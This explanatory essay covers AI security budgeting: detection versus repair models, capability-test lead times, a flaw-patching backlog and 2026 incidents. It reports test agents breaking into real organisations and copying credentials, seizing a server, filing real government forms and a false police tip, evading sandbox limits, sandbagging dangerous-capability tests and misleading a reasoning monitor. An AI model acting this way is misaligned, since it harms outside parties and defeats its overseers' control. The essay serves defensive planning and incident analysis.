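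A faster-growing threat doesn't always call for more detection. *Approaches for estimating benefits and costs of interventions in plant biosecurity* describes studies of how densely to place insect traps. Populations that grow at an intermediate rate may need the most traps, because a slow-growing population can be easy to eradicate even if it is found late, and a very fast-growing one soon reaches a trap.

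The planned response also affects where to look. Yemshanov, Haight and colleagues (2019), in *Managing biological invasions in urban environments with the acceptance sampling approach*, studied the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees, in Winnipeg. Setting money aside for tree removal meant fewer surveys or smaller samples. The best plan for detection alone favoured places where the beetle was most likely to be, but when the plan included removal, most of the money went to places where removing every host tree would do most to stop the spread. An AI company whose monitoring team works only towards a detection target may likewise watch the places with the most incidents rather than those where a response would prevent the most harm.

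All these results come from simulations and optimisation models, not field trials of different budgets. They support leaving ample money for response when funding detection, but they can't be used to set a percentage for AI incidents. Spending more on information first can also be the better choice. Thompson and colleagues cite a study suggesting that managers of red fire ants could benefit from learning how fast the ants spread before taking action.

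### Security spending before and after attackers respond

Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model of security investment weighs spending against the expected loss from a breach. In a simple version, a company expects to lose E if it spends nothing, and spending k halves the loss:

expected loss after spending z = E / (1 + z/k)

The sum of the spending z and the remaining expected loss is smallest when z = √(kE) − k. If the original expected loss E is 100 and k is 25, the company should spend 25, which cuts the expected loss to 50. Under this formula, the company should never spend more than a quarter of the original expected loss, and it should spend nothing if k is at least as large as E. Gordon and Loeb found a limit of about 37% for two broad families of formulas.

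The attacker in this calculation doesn't change plans when the defence improves. In 2024 Ebel and Mitra modelled an attacker who does, and separated the spending needed to discourage an attack from the spending that is best for the defender. Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) goes further by separating money for finding flaws from money for ending a compromise. In a Stackelberg game, one player, here the defender of an AI system, commits first, and the other sees that choice before responding.

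### A race to find the flaw

The attacker and the defender race to find the same flaw. If the defender finds it first, the defender fixes it and there is no compromise. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker can exploit the system until the defender notices and repairs it. Let s be the rate at which the attacker's search succeeds, m the defender's discovery rate and μ the repair rate, so that the average time from compromise to repair is 1/μ. Then

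P(compromise) = s / (s + m)

mean compromise time = P(compromise) / μ

This mean includes the cases in which the defender wins and the compromise time is zero.

The attacker earns v for each unit of compromise time and pays c in advance for each unit of search rate. Writing θ for v/c, the attacker's best reply is

s = √(θm/μ) − m, or zero if this is negative

Searching stops being worthwhile for the attacker once m × μ reaches θ. The defender can therefore deter the attacker by finding flaws faster, repairing compromises faster, or both. Below the threshold, the probability of compromise is 1 − √(mμ/θ) if the attacker responds optimally.

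Majumdar and Chavan's standard case has m = μ = 1 and θ = 4. The table below gives the results of their formulas, and its last column shows what would happen if the attacker kept searching at the original rate.

| | Attacker's search rate | P(compromise) | Mean compromise time | Mean time if search stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Discovery doubled | 0.83 | 29% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
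| Repair doubled | 0.41 | 29% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Both doubled | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.17 |

Doubling either the detection rate or the repair rate reduces the probability of compromise by the same amount. But doubling the repair rate also halves how long each compromise lasts, so it reduces the mean time spent compromised by much more. It also makes attacks less profitable, so the attacker searches less.

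Better discovery can increase the attacker's effort. If attacks are cheap enough for θ to be 32, doubling discovery from 1 to 2 raises the attacker's search rate from 4.7 to 6, because the attacker has to work harder to win the race. The probability of compromise still falls, from 82% to 75%. A company that judged its testing by the number of attempted attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that the testing was failing.

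### What the defender should buy

The defender wants to minimise spending plus the loss from compromises. In the standard case, each unit of compromise time costs 8. The best choice depends on the price of raising each rate by one unit:

- If discovery costs at least 2 and repair at least 6, the defender should buy neither and accept the existing risk.
- If discovery costs no more than 1 or repair no more than 0.25, the defender should buy enough to deter the attacker.
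- At other prices, the defender should buy discovery, repair or both, and accept that attacks will continue.

For example, if discovery costs 1.5 per unit and repair costs 2, the defender should raise discovery from 1 to 1.09 and repair from 1 to 1.63. This lowers the probability of compromise to one in three and the mean compromise time to 0.20. About 90% of the added spending goes to repair, even though it costs more per unit.

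When the defender buys both discovery and repair and attacks continue, cheaper repair leads the defender to buy more repair and less discovery. The probability of compromise stays the same but each compromise becomes shorter, so a board that looked only at the number of breaches would see no improvement.

The best split for deterrence differs from the one given by the square-root rule. The cheapest way to raise the product m × μ to the threshold is to spend equal amounts on the two rates, counting existing capability at its purchase price. If existing capability in one area is already worth more than an equal share, all the new money should go to the other.

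Majumdar and Chavan also varied the cost of attacking while keeping the cost of discovery at 0.6 and of repair at 1.2. They compared a defender who could buy both discovery and repair with one who could buy only discovery.

| Attacker's cost | Mean compromise time, discovery only | Mean compromise time, free choice | What the defender with a free choice buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.79 | 0.30 | Repair only |
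| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 | Both |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Both, enough to deter |

When attacks are cheapest, the defender should put all the new money into repair. The mean compromise time is then 0.30, compared with 0.79 under the best discovery-only budget. The total cost, including the money spent, is 4.10 instead of 6.57. The probability of compromise is only slightly lower, at 73% instead of 79%, so most of the gain comes from ending compromises sooner.

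The 0.79 is a weak baseline, because the mean compromise time would have been only 0.82 with no new spending. Discovery does so little against such a cheap attack that the best discovery-only budget is 0.23, compared with 1.68 for repair. The larger budget explains only part of the difference, since spending 1.68 on discovery would still have left a mean compromise time of about 0.66.

When the attacker's cost is 0.6, both defenders can deter the attack, but the one who can also buy repair spends 2.58 to deter it, compared with 3.40 for the other. Once the attacker's cost reaches 4, neither defender should buy more because existing defences are enough.

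### Where noticing an intrusion fits

In this model, "discovery" means preventing compromises by finding flaws before attackers use them, through automated testing or human red teams. "Repair" covers everything from the start of a compromise to its end, including the detection delay, the decision delay and the response time. Because repair includes detection, a case in which the defender buys only repair does not justify cutting intrusion monitors.

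The square-root rule can divide the repair money further. If the time from compromise to repair is a/x + b/y, the best split makes the repair rate

μ = repair budget / (√a + √b)²

Majumdar and Chavan assume that the rate rises in proportion to the budget. With a = 9 and b = 1, three-quarters of the "repair" budget would go to detecting the compromise. The right values of a and b depend on the organisation's delays, and incidents from 2026 give some idea of how much these vary.

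Broader repairs also reduce the amount of testing a company needs. Suppose a system has 1,000 weaknesses, and each test tries one of them at random. If each repair fixes only the weakness that the test found, the company needs about 7,500 tests on average to fix them all. If the weaknesses fall into ten equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, it needs about 29. These figures come from formulas by Majumdar and Chavan, which assume that repairs work and that later updates don't undo them. Updates to an AI system can easily undo earlier repairs, so some of the budget has to go on retesting them.

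Majumdar and Chavan use illustrative money values and rates, not estimates from attacks on real systems, and their simulations check the formulas, not whether attackers behave this way. The model also assumes that harm grows steadily for as long as a system is compromised. But a thief who copies an AI model's weights in the first hour does most of the harm at once, and repair the next day achieves little. The model also assumes that the returns to discovery and repair do not diminish as spending rises, which makes it more likely that the best budget spends nothing on one of them.

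### When the best detection budget is zero

Nagaraj and Lee model a cyberattack on a group of AI agents in which the defender divides a budget between detection and prevention. By prevention they mean removing an agent's ability to take a catastrophic action, for example by withholding its authority to make payments. They conclude that a defender facing a sufficiently capable attacker should spend nothing on detection. This seems to conflict with all of the above, but the budget in their model doesn't include response.

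The defender divides a budget B, spending D on detection and the rest on prevention. Total risk is

reversible harm × e^(−D) + λ × (1 + δD) × e^(−2(B − D))

where λ is the attacker's capability. The first part is harm that the defender can undo, and detection reduces it. The second part is irreversible harm, which only prevention reduces. The factor 1 + δD represents *deflection*, meaning that an attacker who faces better detection moves effort towards actions that monitors can't stop.

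The best detection budget is zero once λ reaches

reversible harm × e^(2B) / (2 + δ)

With all the other quantities set to 1, this threshold is e²/3, or 2.46. At a capability of 1, the defender should spend about a quarter of the budget on detection. At one and a half times the threshold, total risk is 1.50 if the defender spends nothing on detection and 2.65 if the defender spends half the budget on it.

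This result depends on the assumption that an irreversible action takes no time. By the time a monitor can report the action, the harm is done, so detection can't reduce the second part of the risk. Every dollar spent on detection takes money away from the only defence that works against the worst outcome. Deflection only lowers the threshold. Without deflection, the threshold would be e²/2, or about 3.69, and detection spending would still fall to zero above it.

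Doubling the budget from 1 to 2 also raises the threshold from 2.46 to 18.2, because the defender can pay for strong prevention and still have money left for detection. The result therefore supports paying for prevention first when money is short and some actions are both instant and permanent. It is weaker evidence against detection in general.

Deflection also depends on the attacker having a fixed amount of effort and having to use it somewhere. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, raising detection spending from 0 to 4 increases the share of effort spent on the undetectable route from 14% to almost 100%, and the harm from that route from 0.15 to 0.40. But harm from the detectable route falls from 0.93 to almost nothing, so total harm falls from 1.08 to 0.40. More detection makes things worse overall only if a unit of irreversible harm is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a unit of reversible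 harm. That is plausible for the failure of a payment system, but many ordinary incidents would fall below that ratio. Majumdar and Chavan's attacker, by contrast, can reduce effort or give up, so a better defence can deter attacks, not only redirect them.

The theorem gives no reason to move money from detection to response. It assumes an action that takes no time, which rules out timely response as well as detection. It also doesn't compare detection with response for slower incidents, because its budget has no separate item for response.

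Nagaraj and Lee recognise that the result weakens if the irreversible action takes time. A bank might hold large payments for a day, or require a second person to confirm them. They count such delays as prevention because the delays change what an agent can do, but the delays also give monitors and responders time to act. With a budget of 10 and the earlier values of a and b, a company takes 1.6 days on average to notice and stop a bad payment, so a two-day hold would usually leave enough time. With a one-day hold, the company would need a budget of 16 just to bring the average down to one day.

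## Capability tests as advance warning

Testing what an AI model can do may give months of warning, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it to cause harm. AI companies and government institutes already run such tests, for example by asking a model to break into a simulated computer network.

### What sets the lead time

The clock starts when a model first has the ability. Testers then need time to find it. Attackers need time to obtain it, whether from a public release, by theft or from another developer's model. So

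lead time = time until attackers have the ability − time until testers find it

As with any advance warning, the lead time has to cover both the decision and the response. Suppose attackers get an ability 12 months after a model first has it, testers find it after two, and the defences take 15 months, including the decision. The lead time is ten months, so the defences are ready five months late. Finding the ability on the first day would recover only two of those months. The other three would have to come from building defences faster, keeping the ability from attackers for longer, or predicting it before any model has it.

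### Spreading a limited testing budget

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how testing budgets affect the time it takes to find an ability. They place all tests on a single scale of danger and take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate of how dangerous a model is. Each part of the scale has a *sensitivity*, which rises with the money spent on tests there. The chance that testers have missed a model crossing a danger threshold is

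P(missed) = e^(−S)

where S is the sensitivity added up from the threshold to the model's true level. If the sensitivity is constant at k, the estimate trails the true level by about 1/k.

The scale in their illustration runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI systems rise one level per period. The table compares strong and weak testing, with and without a drop in funding for tests above level 6.

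| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Almost 0 | 0.5 periods |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 |

The average lag is shorter in the last row than in the row above, even though the tests are worse. The average counts only crossings that testers detect, and weak tests miss most of the late ones. A testing team that reported only its average lag would therefore appear to improve after a budget cut weakened its tests.

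The formula also shows where to spend money. Suppose a team can afford a total sensitivity of 2.5 above the threshold. The chance of missing the crossing is 8% whether the team spreads that sensitivity evenly over levels 5 to 10 or concentrates it between levels 5 and 6, but concentrating it cuts the average lag from 1.5 periods to 0.3.

Concentrating all tests at the danger threshold is risky, though, because nobody knows exactly where danger begins. Bova and colleagues find that a team testing only at a distant threshold can't see AI systems approaching it. The team may then be unprepared, or may lose funding because there seems to be little to worry about. A team testing only near the estimated frontier plans each round of tests from estimates that are already too low, so its errors accumulate. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing each period's budget between the two. Tests below the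 threshold can also provide lead time. With a sensitivity of 2, testers would notice a model passing level 4 on average half a period after it happens and half a period before the model reaches level 5.

Starting late costs more, because the team has to build the same tests in less time and knows less about how fast the danger is rising. Competition between developers can cause a similar problem. In one simulation, generous early funding made the estimates accurate at first. Funding then fell, and a large error appeared just past the threshold, after the early results had given people reason to trust the tests.

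### Models that hide their abilities

The model assumes that tests never give false positives. It also leaves out AI systems that underperform on purpose, although Bova and colleagues cite experiments by Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, in which AI systems deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they could not work out the sensitivity of real tests from published results.

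Extra testing can achieve only so much if a model might hide the ability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it would do so on every test. With weak but even testing, the chance of missing the crossing then rises from 8% to 27%. Quadrupling the sensitivity lowers it only to 20%, and more spending on the same kind of test cannot lower it further. The money is then better spent on ways to detect or prevent deliberate underperformance.

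The model also leaves out false positives, which would make real warnings easier to dismiss. Bova and colleagues list this effect as a barrier to acting on test results, especially when a release deadline is close.

### Why underfunded tests give late warnings

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) added data on costs. It measures a task's difficulty by the time a person would need to complete it. The length of task AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months, and a task twice as long cost about twice as much to run. A full evaluation includes tasks of varying difficulty, from those the model would complete 90% of the time to those it would complete only 10% of the time.

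Under these assumptions, the price of a full evaluation also doubles every seven months. A lab with a flat budget could pay for half an evaluation after seven months and a quarter of one after 14, unless running the models became cheaper.

In the simulation, testers who run short of money drop the hardest tasks first. Because those tasks are so expensive, halving the budget removes only about the last doubling in task length. How much this delays the warning depends on how the testers score the results. Bova compares two estimators:

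- The *logistic estimator* fits a curve to the model's success rate at each task length and reads off the length at which it would succeed half the time. Here the danger threshold is a task that would take a person about 12 days.
- The *weighted score* adds up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight. It resembles the usual practice of reporting the percentage of a benchmark that a model solves.

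The logistic estimator detected the crossing promptly even after large budget cuts, but the weighted score did so only with a nearly full budget. With smaller budgets, testers using the weighted score detected the crossing late and were increasingly likely not to detect it at all by 2030. The weighted score stays low because a model can't earn points on tasks that testers have dropped, whereas the logistic estimator's fitted curve can extend beyond the remaining tasks.

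This comparison favours the logistic estimator, because the simulated success rates follow a logistic curve. A real model might improve suddenly on long tasks while its results on short ones barely changed, and the fitted curve would then be wrong. Still, changing the scoring method is probably much cheaper than restoring the hardest tasks, so a lab with a tight budget should try that first.

### Getting the warning to people who can act

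Testers who find a dangerous ability in an AI model usually can't defend against it alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes a system with three roles. *Finders*, such as company staff, government testers and independent researchers, report the ability. A *coordinator* sorts the reports and passes them on. *Defenders*, such as government agencies and AI developers, reduce the danger or use the ability for protection.

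The memo's example is a model that can find and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms that the model can find flaws in some old systems, then arranges for infrastructure companies to use it to find flaws in their own systems and patch them.

The proposed coordinator is an office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It would cost $8 million a year at first and handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, which works out to $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That is cheap if it gives defenders even a few more weeks before a serious threat. But the money covers only sorting reports and checking compliance, so defenders would need their own budgets for everything after that, including patching.

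The federation also identified gaps that money for tests would not fill. There was no clear channel for voluntary reports, and no one was clearly responsible for responding to each kind of threat. A researcher might therefore publish a dangerous finding too early, or a company might keep quiet for fear of legal trouble. Working groups led by specific agencies would take charge of areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

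### A warning about cryptography

Two disclosures in 2026 resemble the memo's example. The more recent one came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography that keeps internet traffic secret. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the announcement. The weaknesses do not affect the government's *post-quantum* standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

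A public sign of this ability had appeared in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. The attacks did not endanger systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing was fortunate because the world was already replacing its older cryptography.

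That replacement is slow. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order had already moved the federal deadline up from 2035 to 2030, and that Google was aiming for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI have now moved up their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and will switch critical systems earlier.

Nobody outside the companies knows the lead time, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. If attackers needed another year to find the same weaknesses, the two companies would finish in time, but an agency working to the end of 2030 would be about three years late. Two developers found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. Attackers can also copy encrypted data now and read it later, so some of the lead time may already be gone for secrets that must be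 kept for years.

Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies have said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". But the agencies haven't said which cryptography is affected, and Soghoian (2026) criticises this silence in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. An organisation that can't replace everything at once needs to know where to begin. But details can also help attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Secrecy does less harm here than it might elsewhere, because much of the advice is the same whichever algorithm is weak. Operators should list the cryptography they use, move to approved versions and decide what to do about equipment that can't be updated.

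In this case defenders could act on the test results, and the new standards were ready. Most of the remaining delay is in installing them. Otto quotes a security executive who wants organisations to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another without disrupting their work. This would also help if the new standards turned out to be weak. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published research that made it "somewhat less confident" over the long run in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, although it found no practical way to break them.

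### More flaws than people can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in ordinary software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. In June it added about 150 more, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months.

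Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September, less than five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI at first limited the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers, so the announcement doesn't mean attackers had them.

Defenders may have had a shorter lead than these dates suggest. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, keeping Mythos private gained little time. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

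Finding flaws soon stopped being the slowest step. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
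| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% (97 of 1,596) in late May. Over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Even when a patch exists, users remain exposed until they install it.

In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, so it may understate the delay. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design fixes.

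The number of patches a week is a better measure. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) recorded 421 patches and 26,153 possible flaws on the dashboard in early September. Over the next eight weeks, maintainers patched about 26 flaws a week while AI found about 1,500 possible new ones. At that rate, patching every flaw already reported would take more than three years.

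### How serious is the backlog?

A count by the security company VulnCheck looks worse. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, where 1,654 findings were marked as duplicates. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, had already noticed in September that the ledger showed far fewer fixes than the dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but argues that some of it misreads Anthropic's figures. He also points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. The 12% therefore describes only the open-source part of the programme.

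Many of the waiting flaws may not matter much. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service were not security flaws. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The flaws may be hard to exploit, attackers may not yet have the tools, or the patches may have come in time.

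So the number of unpatched flaws overstates the danger, but it measures how much work the warning created, because someone has to read each report before rejecting it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This kind of filtering leaves maintainers more time for the flaws that deserve it.

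Patching is much faster when companies repair their own code. Business customers used Anthropic's scanning and repair tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. The comparison with open-source projects is inexact, because the customers chose what to scan and the flaws may have been easier to fix. But it suggests that the delay in patching depends heavily on who is available to do the work.

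### Where the next dollar should go

Before attackers obtain a similar model, the number of flaws that defenders can patch is roughly

flaws patched = patches per week × weeks of lead time

Starting from the November figures, another 26 weeks at the same pace would bring the total number of patched flaws to about 1,300, or 26% of the flaws reported so far. Doubling the pace of patching would bring it to almost 2,000, or 39%. Finding twice as many flaws would add no patches while maintainers are overloaded, unless the new flaws were more urgent than those in the queue.

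An extra 26 weeks of warning would help as much as doubling the pace. But better testing can add at most the time testers now take to find an ability after it appears. If that is a few weeks, better testing can't add 26. Forecasting from tests of weaker models could add more, which is a good reason to keep funding tests of models below the danger threshold.

For open-source software, the next dollar should therefore go to people and tools for checking reports, writing patches and getting users to install them. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support toward this work. For cryptography, the next dollar should go to finding where the old algorithms are in use and replacing them. A company that can already repair its own code quickly may still gain more from finding additional flaws.

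These two cases can't justify cutting capability tests in general, because in both, testers found the ability and defenders knew roughly what to do about it. If no one had tested for a dangerous ability, there would be no backlog to count, and the first sign of the ability might be an attack.

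## How long the AI incidents of 2026 went unnoticed and how fast they were contained

In 2026, AI companies and a government institute disclosed several incidents in which AI agents acted against real organisations without permission. They published enough dates for some of these incidents to compare how long each went unnoticed with how long it took to stop.

### The disclosed cases

Four times in 2026, Claude models that Anthropic was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three of the intrusions, the earliest from April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and stopped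 all its hacking tests that day. It found the three intrusions on 24 July and sent notices to the victims on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The search missed a fourth intrusion, from January, which Anthropic found in August and reported on 9 September.

In two other cases, Claude models submitted forms on real government websites. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form but used the real form when the copy failed to load. It did this once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The other case was the false police tip mentioned earlier, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the tip was sent on 18 July and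 discovered on 28 September, and the police were notified on 7 October.

Another case at Anthropic involved misuse by people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Mythos Preview. The access had been open for several weeks when an outsider alerted Anthropic in April. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

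OpenAI's case was the most damaging. Agents in one of its hacking tests reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents copied private code and some internal data. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's own staff to the cause, according to its August technical report.

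The last case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a hacking test, including trying to get malicious code into a public software project. This began on 25 July. A security monitor flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and AISI ended every run within an hour.

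| Incident | Began | Detected | Contained | Affected parties told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first intrusion | January | August | Not disclosed | By 9 September |
| Anthropic, three later intrusions | April (earliest) | 24 July | Tests stopped 23 July | Notices sent 27 July |
| Contractors' misuse | Not disclosed | April | Within 90 minutes | Not disclosed |
| Visa forms | May, then August | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Early October |
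| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | OpenAI began stopping tests 19 July | 20 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Testing process shut down, date not disclosed | 7 October |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour | Before publication, date not disclosed |

### Which delay was longer

The next table shows the delays between these dates. Most of the reports don't separate deciding from acting, so the third column combines the decision delay and the response time. Where an organisation gave only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delays. The delays for the visa forms are based on the assumption that Anthropic didn't know about the May form before August.

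| Incident | Detection delay | Detection to containment | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first intrusion | 6 to 8 months | Unknown | Under 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three | 12 to 16 weeks | Under a day | 3 days |
| Contractors' misuse | Several weeks | 90 minutes at most | Unknown |
| Visa forms, from the first | 2 to 5 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days | 5.6 hours | 1 day |
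| False police tip | 72 days | Unknown | 9 days |
| AISI | Up to 3 days | Under an hour | Unknown |

Detection took longer than containment in all four cases where both times are known. At OpenAI, detection took about 36 times as long, if containment is measured from the alert to when staff began stopping the tests. At AISI, it took at least 72 times as long if the agents' first action came a full three days before the alert.

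If OpenAI had been spending equal amounts on detection and response, then under the square-root rule it should spend six times as much on detection as on response. On the same assumption, AISI should spend at least eight times as much. Neither has published what it spends, so these ratios are only illustrations. The rule also assumes that each day of delay does the same damage, which poorly describes most of these incidents.

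### What earlier detection would have prevented

Most of the incidents were over long before anyone noticed them. The runs in which Claude models broke into other organisations lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the false police tip took even less time to send. Cutting a three-month detection delay to three weeks wouldn't have shortened any of the break-ins. To interrupt one, Anthropic would have had to notice it within hours.

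Earlier detection could still have prevented repeats. If Anthropic had noticed the visa form in May and fixed the cause, it would have avoided 19 of the 20 applications. The same outside partner had built all the tests that led to the four intrusions, and in each the internet connection was open by mistake. Finding the January intrusion by the end of March might therefore have prevented the other three. For incidents of this type, a better estimate than damage per day is

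harm ≈ harm per incident × number of incidents before someone fixes the cause

Earlier detection also lets victims start repairing the damage sooner. One Claude model copied login details from the company it broke into, and the company couldn't know to change them until Anthropic contacted it.

A detection budget can therefore fund live monitoring or regular reviews of old records. Live monitoring can interrupt an attack, but only if it works within hours. Reviews are slower but can find the first incident before the next one happens. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own cases and found that its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying intrusion because it accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

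Prevention might have taken fewer resources than early warning or response. Anthropic believes the intrusions would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. In October, it turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. But tests without internet access are a less realistic measure of what a model can do, which is why AISI had deliberately opened its connection. AISI now plans finer controls on what agents can reach, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

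### Warnings that OpenAI saw before the intrusion

At OpenAI, staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
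- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. The intrusion at Hugging Face began three days later.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

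Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI didn't immediately connect the two events. It made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The June alert came 14 days before the intrusion, and the observation in May came more than six weeks before it. In July, OpenAI needed less than six hours to start stopping the tests, so either warning left plenty of time to act. Counting from the June alert, OpenAI's main delay is the 22 days it took to stop the tests for good, most of which count as decision delay. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reads the case the same way.

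Another monitor would probably have sent one more alert to the same people. OpenAI needed someone who understood what the alerts meant together and had the authority to keep the tests switched off. Leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board when they allowed the tests to resume. Stopping the tests earlier might not have been enough either, because the repairs in early July kept the agents off the internet for only a day or so after the tests resumed, and a similar repair in June could have failed the same way.

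This part of the story is hard to check from outside. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their review therefore left out the decisions in May and June.

### Complaints about late notice

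Philadelphia's police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police, so telling them on the day of discovery would have shortened the 81-day wait by only 11%. The nine days are still hard to justify, because the message needed little preparation. Anthropic had written to the victims of the three intrusions within three days, and OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day.

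In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest intrusion known at the time had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. He saw nothing in the company's answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. He also asked whether anyone had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July, and wrote that Anthropic had not answered this. If someone had noticed, part of the detection delay would have been decision delay, as at OpenAI.

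The order of events also suggests that disclosing an incident can give other organisations early warning with little effort. OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July, and by 24 July Anthropic had found three of its own, the earliest at least 12 weeks old. Without the announcement, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find them. Publishing quickly also increases the risk of error, and Anthropic later withdrew its early claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation.

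### Incidents missing from the table

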